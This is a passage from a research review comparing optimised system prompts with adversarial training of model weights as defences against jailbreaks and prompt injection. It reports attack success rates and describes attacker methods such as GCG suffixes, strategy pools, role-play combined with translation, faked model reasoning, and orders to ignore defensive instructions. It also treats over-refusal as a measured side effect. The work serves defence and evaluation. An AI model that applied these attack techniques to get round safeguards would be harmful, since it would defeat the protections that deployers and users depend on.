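| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 100% (13) | 99% (14) | 95% (14) |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% (14) | 99% (14) | 100% (17) |
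| GPT-5 Mini | 75% (58) | 47% (73.5) | 69% (38) |

On the first two models, the attacker needed at most three extra queries to get past the defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attacker's success rate by 28 points. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They may well be right, but the attacker would still need more queries. The median query counts leave out tasks on which the search failed, so they understate the effort needed on that model.

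### What a breakable prompt is good for

A prompt can be useful even if it doesn't stop the best attacker. If it cuts the success rate of a common jailbreak from 20 to 2 percent per attempt, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success rises from about 4 to about 35. An automated attack can easily make 35 attempts, but many casual users will give up, and 35 suspicious messages are easier to notice than 4.

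The prompt works best together with a limit on attempts. Suppose the deployer suspends an account after five suspicious messages. An attacker who succeeds on 20 percent of attempts then has a 67 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent for an attacker who succeeds on 2 percent of attempts. Using ten accounts raises that 10 percent chance to 64 percent, so the protection also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

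Shared jailbreaks weaken this argument, because one skilled attacker can do the compute-heavy search and others can copy the result. An attacker can also search on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and the strings broke 15 percent of requests on Qwen3-8B without being optimised against it. The relevant measure is then the compute needed for the first success, divided by the number of people who use it.

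How long a shared jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how hard it was to find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attackers who start at different times and progress slowly against a defended model until somebody releases a universal jailbreak. They then progress as fast as they would with no defence. A deployer can shorten this period of faster progress by replacing the defence. If attackers take 20 days on average to find a new jailbreak and the deployer takes one day to stop it, the model is vulnerable about 5 percent of the time. If the deployer takes 20 days, the model is vulnerable half the time.

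A deployer can replace a system prompt within minutes of finding a better one. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the prompt could act as a key, the one part of a system that may stay secret because its owner can change it. But changing a prompt may protect less than changing a cryptographic key, because a new key makes the old one useless, while a jailbreak that worked against the old prompt may also work against the new one. It probably will if the jailbreak works with no prompt at all, as Nasr and colleagues' remark suggests many do.

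Attackers can automate their attacks with the same tools. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three ordinary prompt optimisers to rewrite harmful requests. This raised the average danger score of Qwen 3 8B's answers from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's search is easier than the defender's because the attacker needs only one message that works for one request, while the defensive prompt has to resist every attack and still let the model help ordinary users.

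### Replacing the prompt after each attack

To find out who wins such an exchange, a researcher would have to let a strong attacker break the prompt, then replace the prompt, attack again, and record the time and compute each side uses. Existing experiments do only parts of this. ICAG and AEGIS replace their prompts after every round, but their attackers are fairly weak, and both papers base their main results on other attacks or real essays rather than a fresh strong attack on each new prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues reran the attacker's search against the GEPA prompt only once. A second round would have been especially informative on Kimi-K2.6, where the first undid most of the prompt's protection.

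The closest test is in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, whose defence changes during the attack but rewrites the user's messages rather than the system prompt. Kaneko and colleagues tracked the target's answers step by step as LLMStinger, the attack that trains its own attacker model, improved its jailbreaks. With their defence, the answers stayed closer to a refusal than to the harmful text throughout. With prompt restoration, which doesn't learn, the answers drifted away from the refusal and slightly towards the harmful text. This is encouraging, but the comparison measures similarity of wording rather than harm, and the attacker wasn't designed to exploit a defence that learns.

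Each replacement prompt also needs a new check for over-refusal. A deployer rushing to stop a jailbreak that is spreading online will be tempted to skip this check, and an attacker could provoke a series of hasty replacements that make the chatbot steadily less useful to other users.

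## Adversarial training of the weights: method and results

Some jailbreaks work whatever the system prompt contains, so a developer who controls the weights can try training the model itself to refuse them.

### One training round

Weight-level adversarial training goes in rounds, like the search for a prompt:

1. Attack the current model with a set of harmful requests.
2. Judge the answers and keep the attacks that worked.
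3. Pair each of these attacks with a refusal.
4. Add harmless requests paired with normal answers.
5. Update the weights to make the paired answers more likely.
6. Attack the updated model and repeat.

Suppose the con man got the model to write his phishing email by calling it part of a novel. The next training set includes his request with a refusal as the correct answer. It should also include requests that look similar but deserve help, such as a request for a scene in which a con man charms a bank clerk, because the model may otherwise learn to refuse fiction.

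In its simplest form, step 5 minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid u^\star)\;-\;\lambda\,\log p_\theta(y_h\mid u_h)$$

averaged over the training set. Here *θ* stands for the weights, $u^\star$ for an attacked request, $y_r$ for the refusal, $u_h$ for a harmless request and $y_h$ for its normal answer. The number *λ* sets how much the harmless requests count. PAT minimises nearly the same sum by swapping tokens in its prefix, but here ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights.

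Most of the recent methods use reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared answer. In the version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same message and a judge gives each answer *i* a reward $r_i$. The update then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

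If the model refuses a jailbreak in two of eight answers, earning 1 for each, and complies in the other six, earning 0, the refusals get an advantage of about 1.7 and the rest about −0.6. If it complies in all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that jailbreak. So this kind of training can strengthen refusals that the model already gives sometimes, but it can't easily create them where the model always complies.

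### Attacks on text, embeddings and hidden states

The main methods from 2024 are no longer current, but later papers still use them as baselines. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, trains the model against GCG suffixes. A user could send these suffixes as text, but GCG takes a long time to find them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the embeddings instead, where gradient descent can find a damaging change much faster. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states. Users can't type a perturbed embedding or hidden state, so both methods protect against text jailbreaks only if resistance to these attacks carries over to text.

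Circuit Breakers also changes the weights. It alters the internal representations that lead to harmful output so that the model can't continue a harmful answer, rather than mainly training the model to refuse.

Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, a paper for a conference next February, compared all four methods on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over GCG, PAIR and TAP, the attack success rate was 65.1 percent with no defence, 29.4 with R2D2, 22.4 with CAT, 21.7 with LAT and 12.4 with Circuit Breakers. Each rate is the average of two scoring methods, GPT-4o as a judge and a check for refusal phrases. Garbled output with no refusal phrase would therefore count as half a successful attack, which may understate how well Circuit Breakers worked.

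The older methods also tend to cause over-refusal. According to *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), these methods teach the model to recognise surface signs of harm, and its answers to harmless requests get worse as the training attacks get stronger.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers with the kind of trained attacker that had broken RPO. The attacker succeeded on 100 percent of HarmBench's requests. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2 percent, and an adaptive search raised that to 96 percent.

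They compare these failures with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Optimising the attacks inside the training loop did give real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in the loop. If language models behave the same way, a developer has to keep attacking the model as it changes.

### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a plain request as an attack, then answers that attack without seeing the reasoning that went into it. A safety classifier scores the result, and reinforcement learning updates the shared weights for both roles.

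Much of the difficulty is keeping the defender from refusing everything. So some of the plain requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look dangerous while keeping them harmless. The attacker wins if the defender refuses one.

Suppose the defender gains 1 point for a harmless answer and loses 1 for a harmful one, then gains or loses another point depending on whether it chose correctly between refusing and answering. A defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests but 0 on harmless ones, while one that refuses only harmful requests scores 2 on both. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping a request's original intent, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

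Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt brought the score below zero, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

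The proof is sound but of little use to a deployer. A model that refuses everything satisfies its guarantee, "safe" means whatever the classifier labels safe, and the paper acknowledges that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

Self-RedTeam reduced attack success by up to 95 percent across five Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training only on the game's rewards made the models worse at open-ended conversation, so Liu and colleagues offer the option of mixing in ordinary training on the model's own answers.

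### Separate attacker and defender

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that one set of weights can't serve two opposed goals well, so they train separate attacker and defender models. An ordinary Llama model mostly refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so they first teach the attacker 20 ways to rewrite them, using worked reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then alternate between training the defender with GRPO and training the attacker, keeping the other model fixed each time. Half of the 30,000 requests are harmful and half are harmless. In time the attacker began to combine strategies, such as role-play with translation into French.

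They too offer a guarantee, which they call stronger. It assumes that the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a refusal is always available and counts as safe, so the best possible answer must also be safe.

The next table gives results, as percentages, for the original model, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, in that order. The two attack columns show results for ready-made jailbreaks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

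| Model | ASR, WildGuardTest | ASR, WildJailbreak | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 / 25.5 / 2.3 | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8 | 94.0 / 90.4 / 94.5 | 33.7 / 34.3 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8 / 6.5 / 0.9 | 58.3 / 40.2 / 7.6 | 93.6 / 92.4 / 88.8 | 38.1 / 42.5 / 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 / 9.4 / 1.2 | 65.9 / 21.4 / 14.7 | 90.8 / 94.9 / 93.2 | 24.2 / 21.4 / 24.1 |

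MAGIC greatly lowered attack success, with almost no loss of performance in ordinary use for the two smaller models. But the 14-billion-parameter model lost 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and answered fewer of XSTest's safe questions, which doesn't fit the claim that MAGIC keeps models helpful at every size.

The attack columns overstate MAGIC's robustness. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the rewards during training, so the defender had been optimised for the same judge that scored it. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part of it. None of the jailbreaks in these columns adapted to the defended model.

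Wen and colleagues also ran attacks directly on the defended Qwen2.5-7B, using HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo is a successor to AutoDAN that collects reusable strategies. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
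| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

MAGIC still does better, but by a much smaller margin. It cut successful attacks by 94 percent on WildGuardTest, but here it cut PAIR's by only 43 percent and AutoDAN-Turbo's by 27 percent. GCG succeeded less often against MAGIC than the plain requests did, so that run was probably too weak to be informative. In a further test, where the attacker could spread a request over several turns and try ten plans for each request, the success rate fell only from 94.9 to 85.4 percent.

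The comparison with Self-RedTeam doesn't show that separate weights are better, because MAGIC's attacker was also first trained on Gemini's reasoning. A fair test would give the shared model the same initial training.

### Letting the attacker find its own methods

CHASE gives its attacker no jailbreaks to imitate. Markasserithodi and colleagues only ask it to rewrite a request while keeping the intent, and let reinforcement learning discover what works on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward is a product:

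$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor is zero if the model refuses and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The second, the intent score, measures how far the answer serves the original request. Suppose a rewrite gets a detailed but harmless answer that scores 0.9 on the first factor and 0.1 on the second. Averaging the two would give a reward of 0.5, but multiplying them gives only 0.09, so the attacker gets little reward for changing the subject.

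The defender then trained with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had worked. It therefore refused none of the rewrites at first, which gave GRPO the least to learn from. Occasional refusals still turned up, and after this stage it refused 48 percent. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers to each rewrite and kept the best refusal, or had another model write one if there was none. Supervised training on these refusals, mixed with normal answers to harmless requests, made the defender refuse more consistently.

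They tested the result against five attacks not used in training. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer, fell by 43.2 percent. For PAIR, which adapts to refusals, it fell by only 20 to 28 percent. Translating JailbreakBench's requests into less common languages became more effective, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. Because 0.115 is an average, it could mean that about one answer in nine was fully harmful, though the paper dismisses answers at that level as containing almost nothing usable.

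The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, a result given in the paper's abstract. But its MT-Bench score fell severely, from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more of XSTest's safe questions, mainly those involving fiction and role-play. Despite these added refusals, handwritten jailbreaks, which cast the model in a fixed role, still succeeded 27.8 percent of the time. All these results come from a single cycle of attack and defence, although the design allows for many.

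MACE, the method that Li and Song propose, takes more care over which attacks the defender sees. The attacker searches a tree in which each step rewrites the request again, using one of eight kinds of trick, to a depth of up to eight. The search follows branches that have done well but also tries neglected ones, and it stops after 50 candidates per request. Training then gives more credit for resisting attacks that were hard to find. If *S* of *N* searches for a request succeeded, and an attack took *L* rewrites, its difficulty is

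$$d=1-\frac{S}{N\,L}$$

If half the searches succeed, an attack found in one step has a difficulty of 0.5, and one found in four steps has a difficulty of 0.875. Li and Song call this only a rule of thumb, since an attack that always works after eight steps still gets 0.875.

The defender also trains on attacks from the previous round that still work after the update. This makes old attacks less likely to start working again, but the defender stops training on an attack after it fails once.

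After four rounds, the average success rate of GCG, PAIR and TAP on the four models had fallen from 65.1 to 8.8 percent. However, the final attacker succeeded against the final defender 17.5 percent of the time on new requests, twice that average. Training affected ordinary use only slightly. Over-refusal rose by about 2 points or less on the three models tested for it, and helpfulness scores fell by at most 0.18 out of 10. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the whole process took 48 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

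In Li and Song's experiments, freezing the attacker so that it stopped learning weakened the defence more than twice as much as leaving out the surviving attacks. In Wen and colleagues' MAGIC, a learning attacker mainly helped the defender learn not to refuse harmless requests. With a frozen attacker, WildJailbreak's attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the full method. But the model trained with the frozen attacker answered only 81.2 percent of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 94.5 percent for the full method, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 23.5. Training on plain harmful requests with no attacker also gave a 12.7 percent attack success rate, but the model then answered only half of the harmless requests that had been made to look like attacks.

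### A new attacker against the released defenders

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these defended models with an attack that none of them had trained against. The attack uses Mistral-7B, an old and small model, to write its messages, and never changes that model's weights. It draws on a pool of 200 written strategies, some collected from public sources and others made by combining and altering existing ones. A strategy enters the pool only if it works at least 80 percent of the time on undefended Qwen2.5-7B. Against a new target, the attack applies one strategy, adds a second and a third if the first fails, and records which combinations worked.

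The program may send up to 60 messages per harmful request, and an attack counts as a success only if GPT-4o gives the answer the worst of five possible ratings. Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA) also trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The production models in the table were tested on HarmBench's requests.

| Target | ASR (%) | Average messages |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 2.8 |
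| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 12.5 |
| LSA | 92 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2 | 28.2 |

Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between 2.3 percent on WildGuardTest and 100 percent here, since 60 independent messages, each with a 2.3 percent chance of working, would succeed on about 75 percent of requests. But the program needed fewer than three messages on average, so roughly one in three worked. The success rate of WildGuardTest's ready-made jailbreaks was therefore far too low an estimate of what an attacker could do.

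The count for Qwen2.5-7B is low partly because the pool consists of strategies chosen for breaking the undefended version of that model, and many of them evidently still worked after MAGIC's training. Qi and colleagues don't report how many messages the undefended versions would have taken. For Qwen2.5-7B the entry test suggests one or two, so the training may have slowed the attacker a little, but it clearly didn't stop it.

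Their own method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and trains a separate filter against the attacker. They start from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and train it for 20 rounds on 500 examples each, 90 percent of them harmless. Averaged over nine test sets, the share of harmful prompts the filter caught rose from 84.7 to 95.0 percent. The same amount of training on a fixed set of attacks gave 89.6 percent, and training on fresh attacks from an unchanging pool gave at most 92.5 percent. Kinds of attack kept out of training succeeded 54 percent of the time against an early version of the filter and 26 percent of the time against the last version.

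This experiment also measured how the harmless half of the training data affects the filter. The finished filter let through 80 percent of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. That fell to 59 percent when Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training examples as attacks, and to 25 percent when they removed the harmless examples altogether. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the finished filter did.

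### GPT-Red and production models

All the defended models discussed so far are small, and academic groups trained most of them on modest budgets. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes adversarial training at the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs. The figures are OpenAI's own and concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an internal attack model, by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defender models that were trained at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red receives a reward for a valid success. Defenders receive a reward for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, so they get none for doing nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training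 GPT-5.6. The company says it keeps the attack model separate from anything it releases.

In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It also took over an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that the model fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that fakes the model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that normal abilities didn't suffer and that it tested for over-refusal, but it publishes no scores for either.

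GPT-Red's 0.05 percent success rate is impressive, but a rate that low is easiest to achieve against the attacker the model trained on, even in new scenarios. If the faked reasoning still works in close to 10 percent of attempts, GPT-Red could succeed far more often by using it more, so its overall success rate may not reflect the model's weakest point. Human attackers might also find that weakness. GPT-Red easily beat the human testers, but in a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 human competitors together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

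A deployer can learn little from any of this about jailbreaks on a large model. OpenAI says it has used forerunners of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3, which would include GPT-5.5. DARWIN's program jailbroke GPT-5.5 on 93.7 percent of requests. Together, the two reports suggest that training against instructions hidden in documents does little to stop a user who wants something harmful.

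MAGIC's failures don't show that the same training would fail on a larger scale, either. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted for about twice as many messages as the smaller one, but the attacks eventually succeeded every time, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted better than any other model in the table, but the test can't show whether this was due to adversarial training, a filter or something else. To find out what training at OpenAI's scale achieves, someone outside the company would have to train a new attacker to attempt both jailbreaks and prompt injections against the finished GPT-5.6 Sol.

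## Prompt or weights: the two compared

A fair comparison would use the same model and the same amount of computing for each defence, run new attacks against both, and score the results with the same judge. *Sysformer* comes closest to this. Sharma and colleagues tested a fixed soft prompt, their own request-dependent network and ordinary fine-tuning on the same five models.

### Fine-tuning against two kinds of prompt

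The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a correction to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix *W*, the corrected version is

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. Training adjusts *A* and *B* and leaves *W* alone. Sharma and colleagues set *r* to 16, so a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

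They score each defence by its refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers everything. These are the gaps in percentage points, on requests with no attack added:

| Model | JailbreakBench: soft prompt | LoRA | Sysformer | StrongREJECT: soft prompt | LoRA | Sysformer |
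|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33 | 73 | 77 | 27 | 73 | 62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43 | 87 | 83 | doubtful | 90 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 87 | 93 | 70 | 100 | 97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 | 43 | 70 | 20 | 42 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 73 | 77 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

Sharma and colleagues write that Sysformer matches or outperforms LoRA. Its refusal gap is better than LoRA's in five of the ten comparisons, worse in four and tied in one. Its average gap is 79 points, against 76 for LoRA, but the whole lead comes from Phi. On the other four models, LoRA is ahead by less than a point. Given how small the test sets are, the two methods are about level.

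The soft prompt is the more relevant comparison for most methods in this field because, like RPO's suffix or a written instruction, it stays the same for every message. LoRA beats it every time, by an average of 27 points. That average leaves out Llama-2 on StrongREJECT, where the published soft-prompt figures look like a copying error. They are identical to Zephyr's on JailbreakBench and include a refusal rate of 40 percent, which is impossible with 94 harmful requests.

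The soft prompt may have been a weak baseline, so this result may overstate the advantage of changing the weights. Tuning the soft prompt on Llama-3.1 changed none of the four refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues tried the same two learning rates for every method, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and prompt tuning often needs much larger ones. Chen and colleagues' five artificial tokens had a far bigger effect, although that was against prompt injection.

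Sysformer is hard to count as a prompt. It leaves the model's weights frozen, but on Llama-3.1-8B it trains on the order of 100 million parameters of its own. LoRA, which changes the weights, would train about 42 million even if it covered every matrix in every layer.

The experiment also provides little evidence about adversarial training, because it used ordinary fine-tuning and the table covers only requests without attacks. Sharma and colleagues did not match the computing used for each method, and they decline to compare training times because the best settings differ between methods.

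### What the prompt papers used as rivals

Mo and colleagues didn't test PAT against an adversarially trained model. The closest method in their comparison is SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes a second copy of the model to refuse harmful requests. In their set-up, SafeDecoding uses this copy to adjust the probabilities of the first two tokens of each answer.

On Vicuna-7B, the average attack success rate over five attacks was 4.2 percent with SafeDecoding and 1.8 percent with PAT. On Llama-2-7B, both defences reduced it to 0.8 percent, but SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 6.07, while PAT left it at 6.78. PAT's 15-token prefix therefore did at least as well as SafeDecoding's fine-tuned copy of the whole model. This is only modest evidence in favour of prompts, because the attackers didn't know about the defence, and because SafeDecoding trains its copy on plain harmful requests,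 whereas PAT trains its prefix against an attack that keeps changing.

In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues also compared Defensive Prompt Patch with DRO, but DRO is another soft prompt. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate was 2.0 percent with their patch and 28.3 percent with DRO, though DRO had the higher win rate, 85 percent against 75. They judged attack success with a list of refusal phrases, which makes the patch look better than it is.

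Mo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is much more expensive than a prompt because language models have so many parameters. Their own settings make this doubtful. In each of 100 epochs, PAT tries 512 versions of the attack on 25 harmful requests, then 512 versions of the prefix on 25 harmful and 25 harmless ones. That comes to

$$100\times512\times(25+50)=3{,}840{,}000$$

runs through the model. Training on one example costs about as much as three runs, because the gradient has to pass back through the model as well. PAT's search therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as fine-tuning on 1.3 million examples of similar length. The LoRA training in *Sysformer* used about 5,000 at most on JailbreakBench, counting repeats and optional extra data.

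Adversarial training requires more than that, because the developer also has to generate attacks against a changing model. But PAT's figure includes generating its own attacks, which accounts for only a third of the total. Keeping the model frozen during the search saves memory and storage.

None of these experiments tests both methods with the same budget and against the same adaptive attacks, so the claim that an optimised prompt can replace adversarial training, or the reverse, rests on indirect evidence.

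### Using both

A developer can also train the weights and then optimise a prompt for the trained model. Sharma and colleagues say that Sysformer is compatible with any fine-tuning method, and the 2026 work on augmented democracy used preference training first and then 20 artificial tokens.

Two teams' results give a rough idea of how well the two methods can work together. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red's forerunners suggests that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had already been adversarially trained against prompt injection. Hidden text still planted false memories in both models almost every time until Pulipaka and colleagues added their GEPA prompt. The prompt stopped most attacks, even after the attacker had adapted to it.

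So a prompt can protect against a weakness that remains after training. However, OpenAI's attacks may not have included this kind of memory, and these figures don't show whether the training made the prompt work better.

To find out whether combining the defences helps, a researcher would test the same model with no defence, with each defence alone, and with both. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of jailbreaks get past the training and 20 percent get past the prompt. If the two defences fail independently, 6 percent get past both. If every jailbreak that gets past the prompt also gets past the training, 20 percent get past both, so adding the training to the prompt blocks no more jailbreaks.

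RPO's results suggest that prompting and training overlap a good deal, because the suffix mostly strengthens refusals the model already tended to give. But training could also create weak refusals that a prompt then strengthens, in which case the two together would do better than 6 percent. The overlap probably differs between kinds of attack.

### Access, speed and the next model

The clearest advantage of prompts is that a firm renting a closed model can write its own system prompt, but can change the weights only if the provider sells fine-tuning, and then only in the ways the provider allows. Soft prompts and networks such as Sysformer lack this advantage. Training them also requires enough memory to send gradients back through the model, which is why Sharma and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

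Renting a model also has a drawback for a firm that relies on the system prompt, because the provider can retrain the model while the prompt stays the same. The firm has to repeat its tests after every update, including those it didn't ask for.

For small models, search time differs little between the two methods, although prompts are also supposed to be much faster to replace. ICAG levelled off after five to ten hours on one consumer graphics card, and Li and Song's adversarial training took 48 GPU-hours, or six hours if split evenly across eight GPUs. The gap widens with model size, since OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the scale of its largest post-training runs, which would take any firm more than a few hours to repeat.

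Testing and release also take time. New weights can change anything the model does, from arithmetic to tone, so a careful developer retests all of it. A new prompt can cause similar side effects, but the deployer can undo it by restoring the old text. The deployer can also write an emergency rule by hand and put it in place within minutes, then take longer over a proper search or a training run. Developers cannot recall weights that the public has already downloaded, or prompts that came with them.

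A LoRA correction can work on a new model only if that model's matrices have the same shape and similar values. Qi and colleagues give this as a reason to train a separate filter, which can protect any model. A deployer can paste a text prompt into the new system, but the prompt may do harm there, as RPO's suffix seemed to on some newer models.

With either method, the attacks and harmless requests a deployer collects are likely to stay useful for longer than the defence built from them, because the deployer can reuse them in a new prompt search or training run on any later model.

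### How much each can change

A 20-token string from Llama-2's vocabulary carries at most

$$20\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 299\ \text{bits}$$

which is less than 40 bytes. LoRA's 42 million numbers take up 84 million bytes at the usual 16 bits each. Those 40 bytes can have a large effect only because they select among behaviours that earlier training has put into the weights.

Phi-3.5-mini shows how difficult that selection can be. It refused few of JailbreakBench's harmful requests with either fixed prompt, 60 percent after LoRA, and 90 percent with Sysformer, which left its weights unchanged. Phi could therefore already refuse most of these requests, although the first two results alone could suggest that it had never learned to and needed new weights. Before retraining a model that seems unable to refuse, a developer should try a stronger prompt search. Sysformer can, however, give the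 model inputs that no text could produce.

A prompt can't remove dangerous knowledge from the weights or teach the model to recognise a code or language it has never learned. Training could do either in principle, although refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place.

### Who can remove the defence

Anyone who runs an open model can delete its system prompt. When Xiong and colleagues removed Llama-2's default safety prompt for their research, the success rate of GCG rose from 36 to 55 percent, and the model's win rate on ordinary questions rose from 64 to 81 percent. People with no interest in jailbreaks therefore had a good reason to remove the prompt, even though doing so would make the model easier to attack.

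Removing safety training takes more work, because somebody has to train the model again. A determined person with suitable hardware could do it, and it can also happen by accident. A 2023 paper cited by Sharma and colleagues covers how fine-tuning compromises a model's safety even when users don't intend it. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

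On a hosted service, a user can't delete the system prompt but can tell the model to disregard it. Xiong and colleagues tested a direct order to ignore the defensive instructions on 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, it succeeded 12 percent of the time against Self-Reminder, 3 percent against goal prioritisation and 1 percent against their own patch. It never worked on Llama-2. Refusals trained into the weights contain no instruction for a user to override, though other jailbreaks can still bypass them.

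The deployer's own staff can also remove a prompt's defences. A system prompt often contains rules about tone, prices and opening hours, and an employee who shortens it to save money may cut the sentence that was stopping a jailbreak. Running the attack tests after every edit would catch this.

### Reading the defence

Optimising a prompt in plain language produces instructions that a developer can read, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model the same behaviour without leaving a readable record. This matters most when the judge rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, Xiong and colleagues' patch for Mistral tells the model to open with "I'm sorry", one of the phrases their judge counted as a refusal. Anyone who reads the patch can spot the trick at once. If a developer had trained the weights using the same judge, the model might have picked up the same habit, and the developer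 would have had to read many answers to discover it.

A readable prompt is also easy to correct. An auditor can delete a suspicious sentence, rerun the tests and see what changes. Deleting one rule at a time from the 22 that ICAG generated for Vicuna would take 22 test runs. The auditor could then remove every rule that made no difference, but would have to test the shortened list as a whole. If two rules stop the same attack, deleting either one has no effect, but deleting both lets the attack through.

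An auditor can understand every word of a system prompt and still misjudge its effect. The Llama-2 patch that asks only for "a thorough response" stopped most ready-made attacks, but reading it would tell an auditor almost nothing about that effect. Instructions can also work by association. As a hypothetical example, a model told "You are a compliance officer at a bank" might refuse more often because people in that job do, even though the prompt doesn't mention refusal.

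Xiong and colleagues measure interpretability by perplexity, which is low when GPT-4 finds a text easy to predict:

| Defensive text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 26 |
| Goal prioritisation | 41 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 57 |
| Self-Reminder | 298 |
| RPO | 8,781 |

This score separates RPO's gibberish from English, but it only measures fluency. The patch scores five times better than Self-Reminder, although Self-Reminder plainly tells the model not to produce harmful content and the patch doesn't mention harm. A better measure would be whether people can predict from a prompt which requests the model will refuse.

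Soft prompts fail that test completely because they consist of numbers that correspond to no words. Sysformer is even harder to audit because it produces different numbers for every message. A loss term can keep these numbers close to the deployer's original prompt, but Sharma and colleagues treat it as optional, and numerical closeness doesn't guarantee the same meaning. An auditor has to rely mainly on testing for all of these, as for weights.

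Attackers were far more successful against PAT once they knew its prefix, so a deployer may want to let outside auditors read its prompt in confidence rather than publish it.

### What 500 tokens cost

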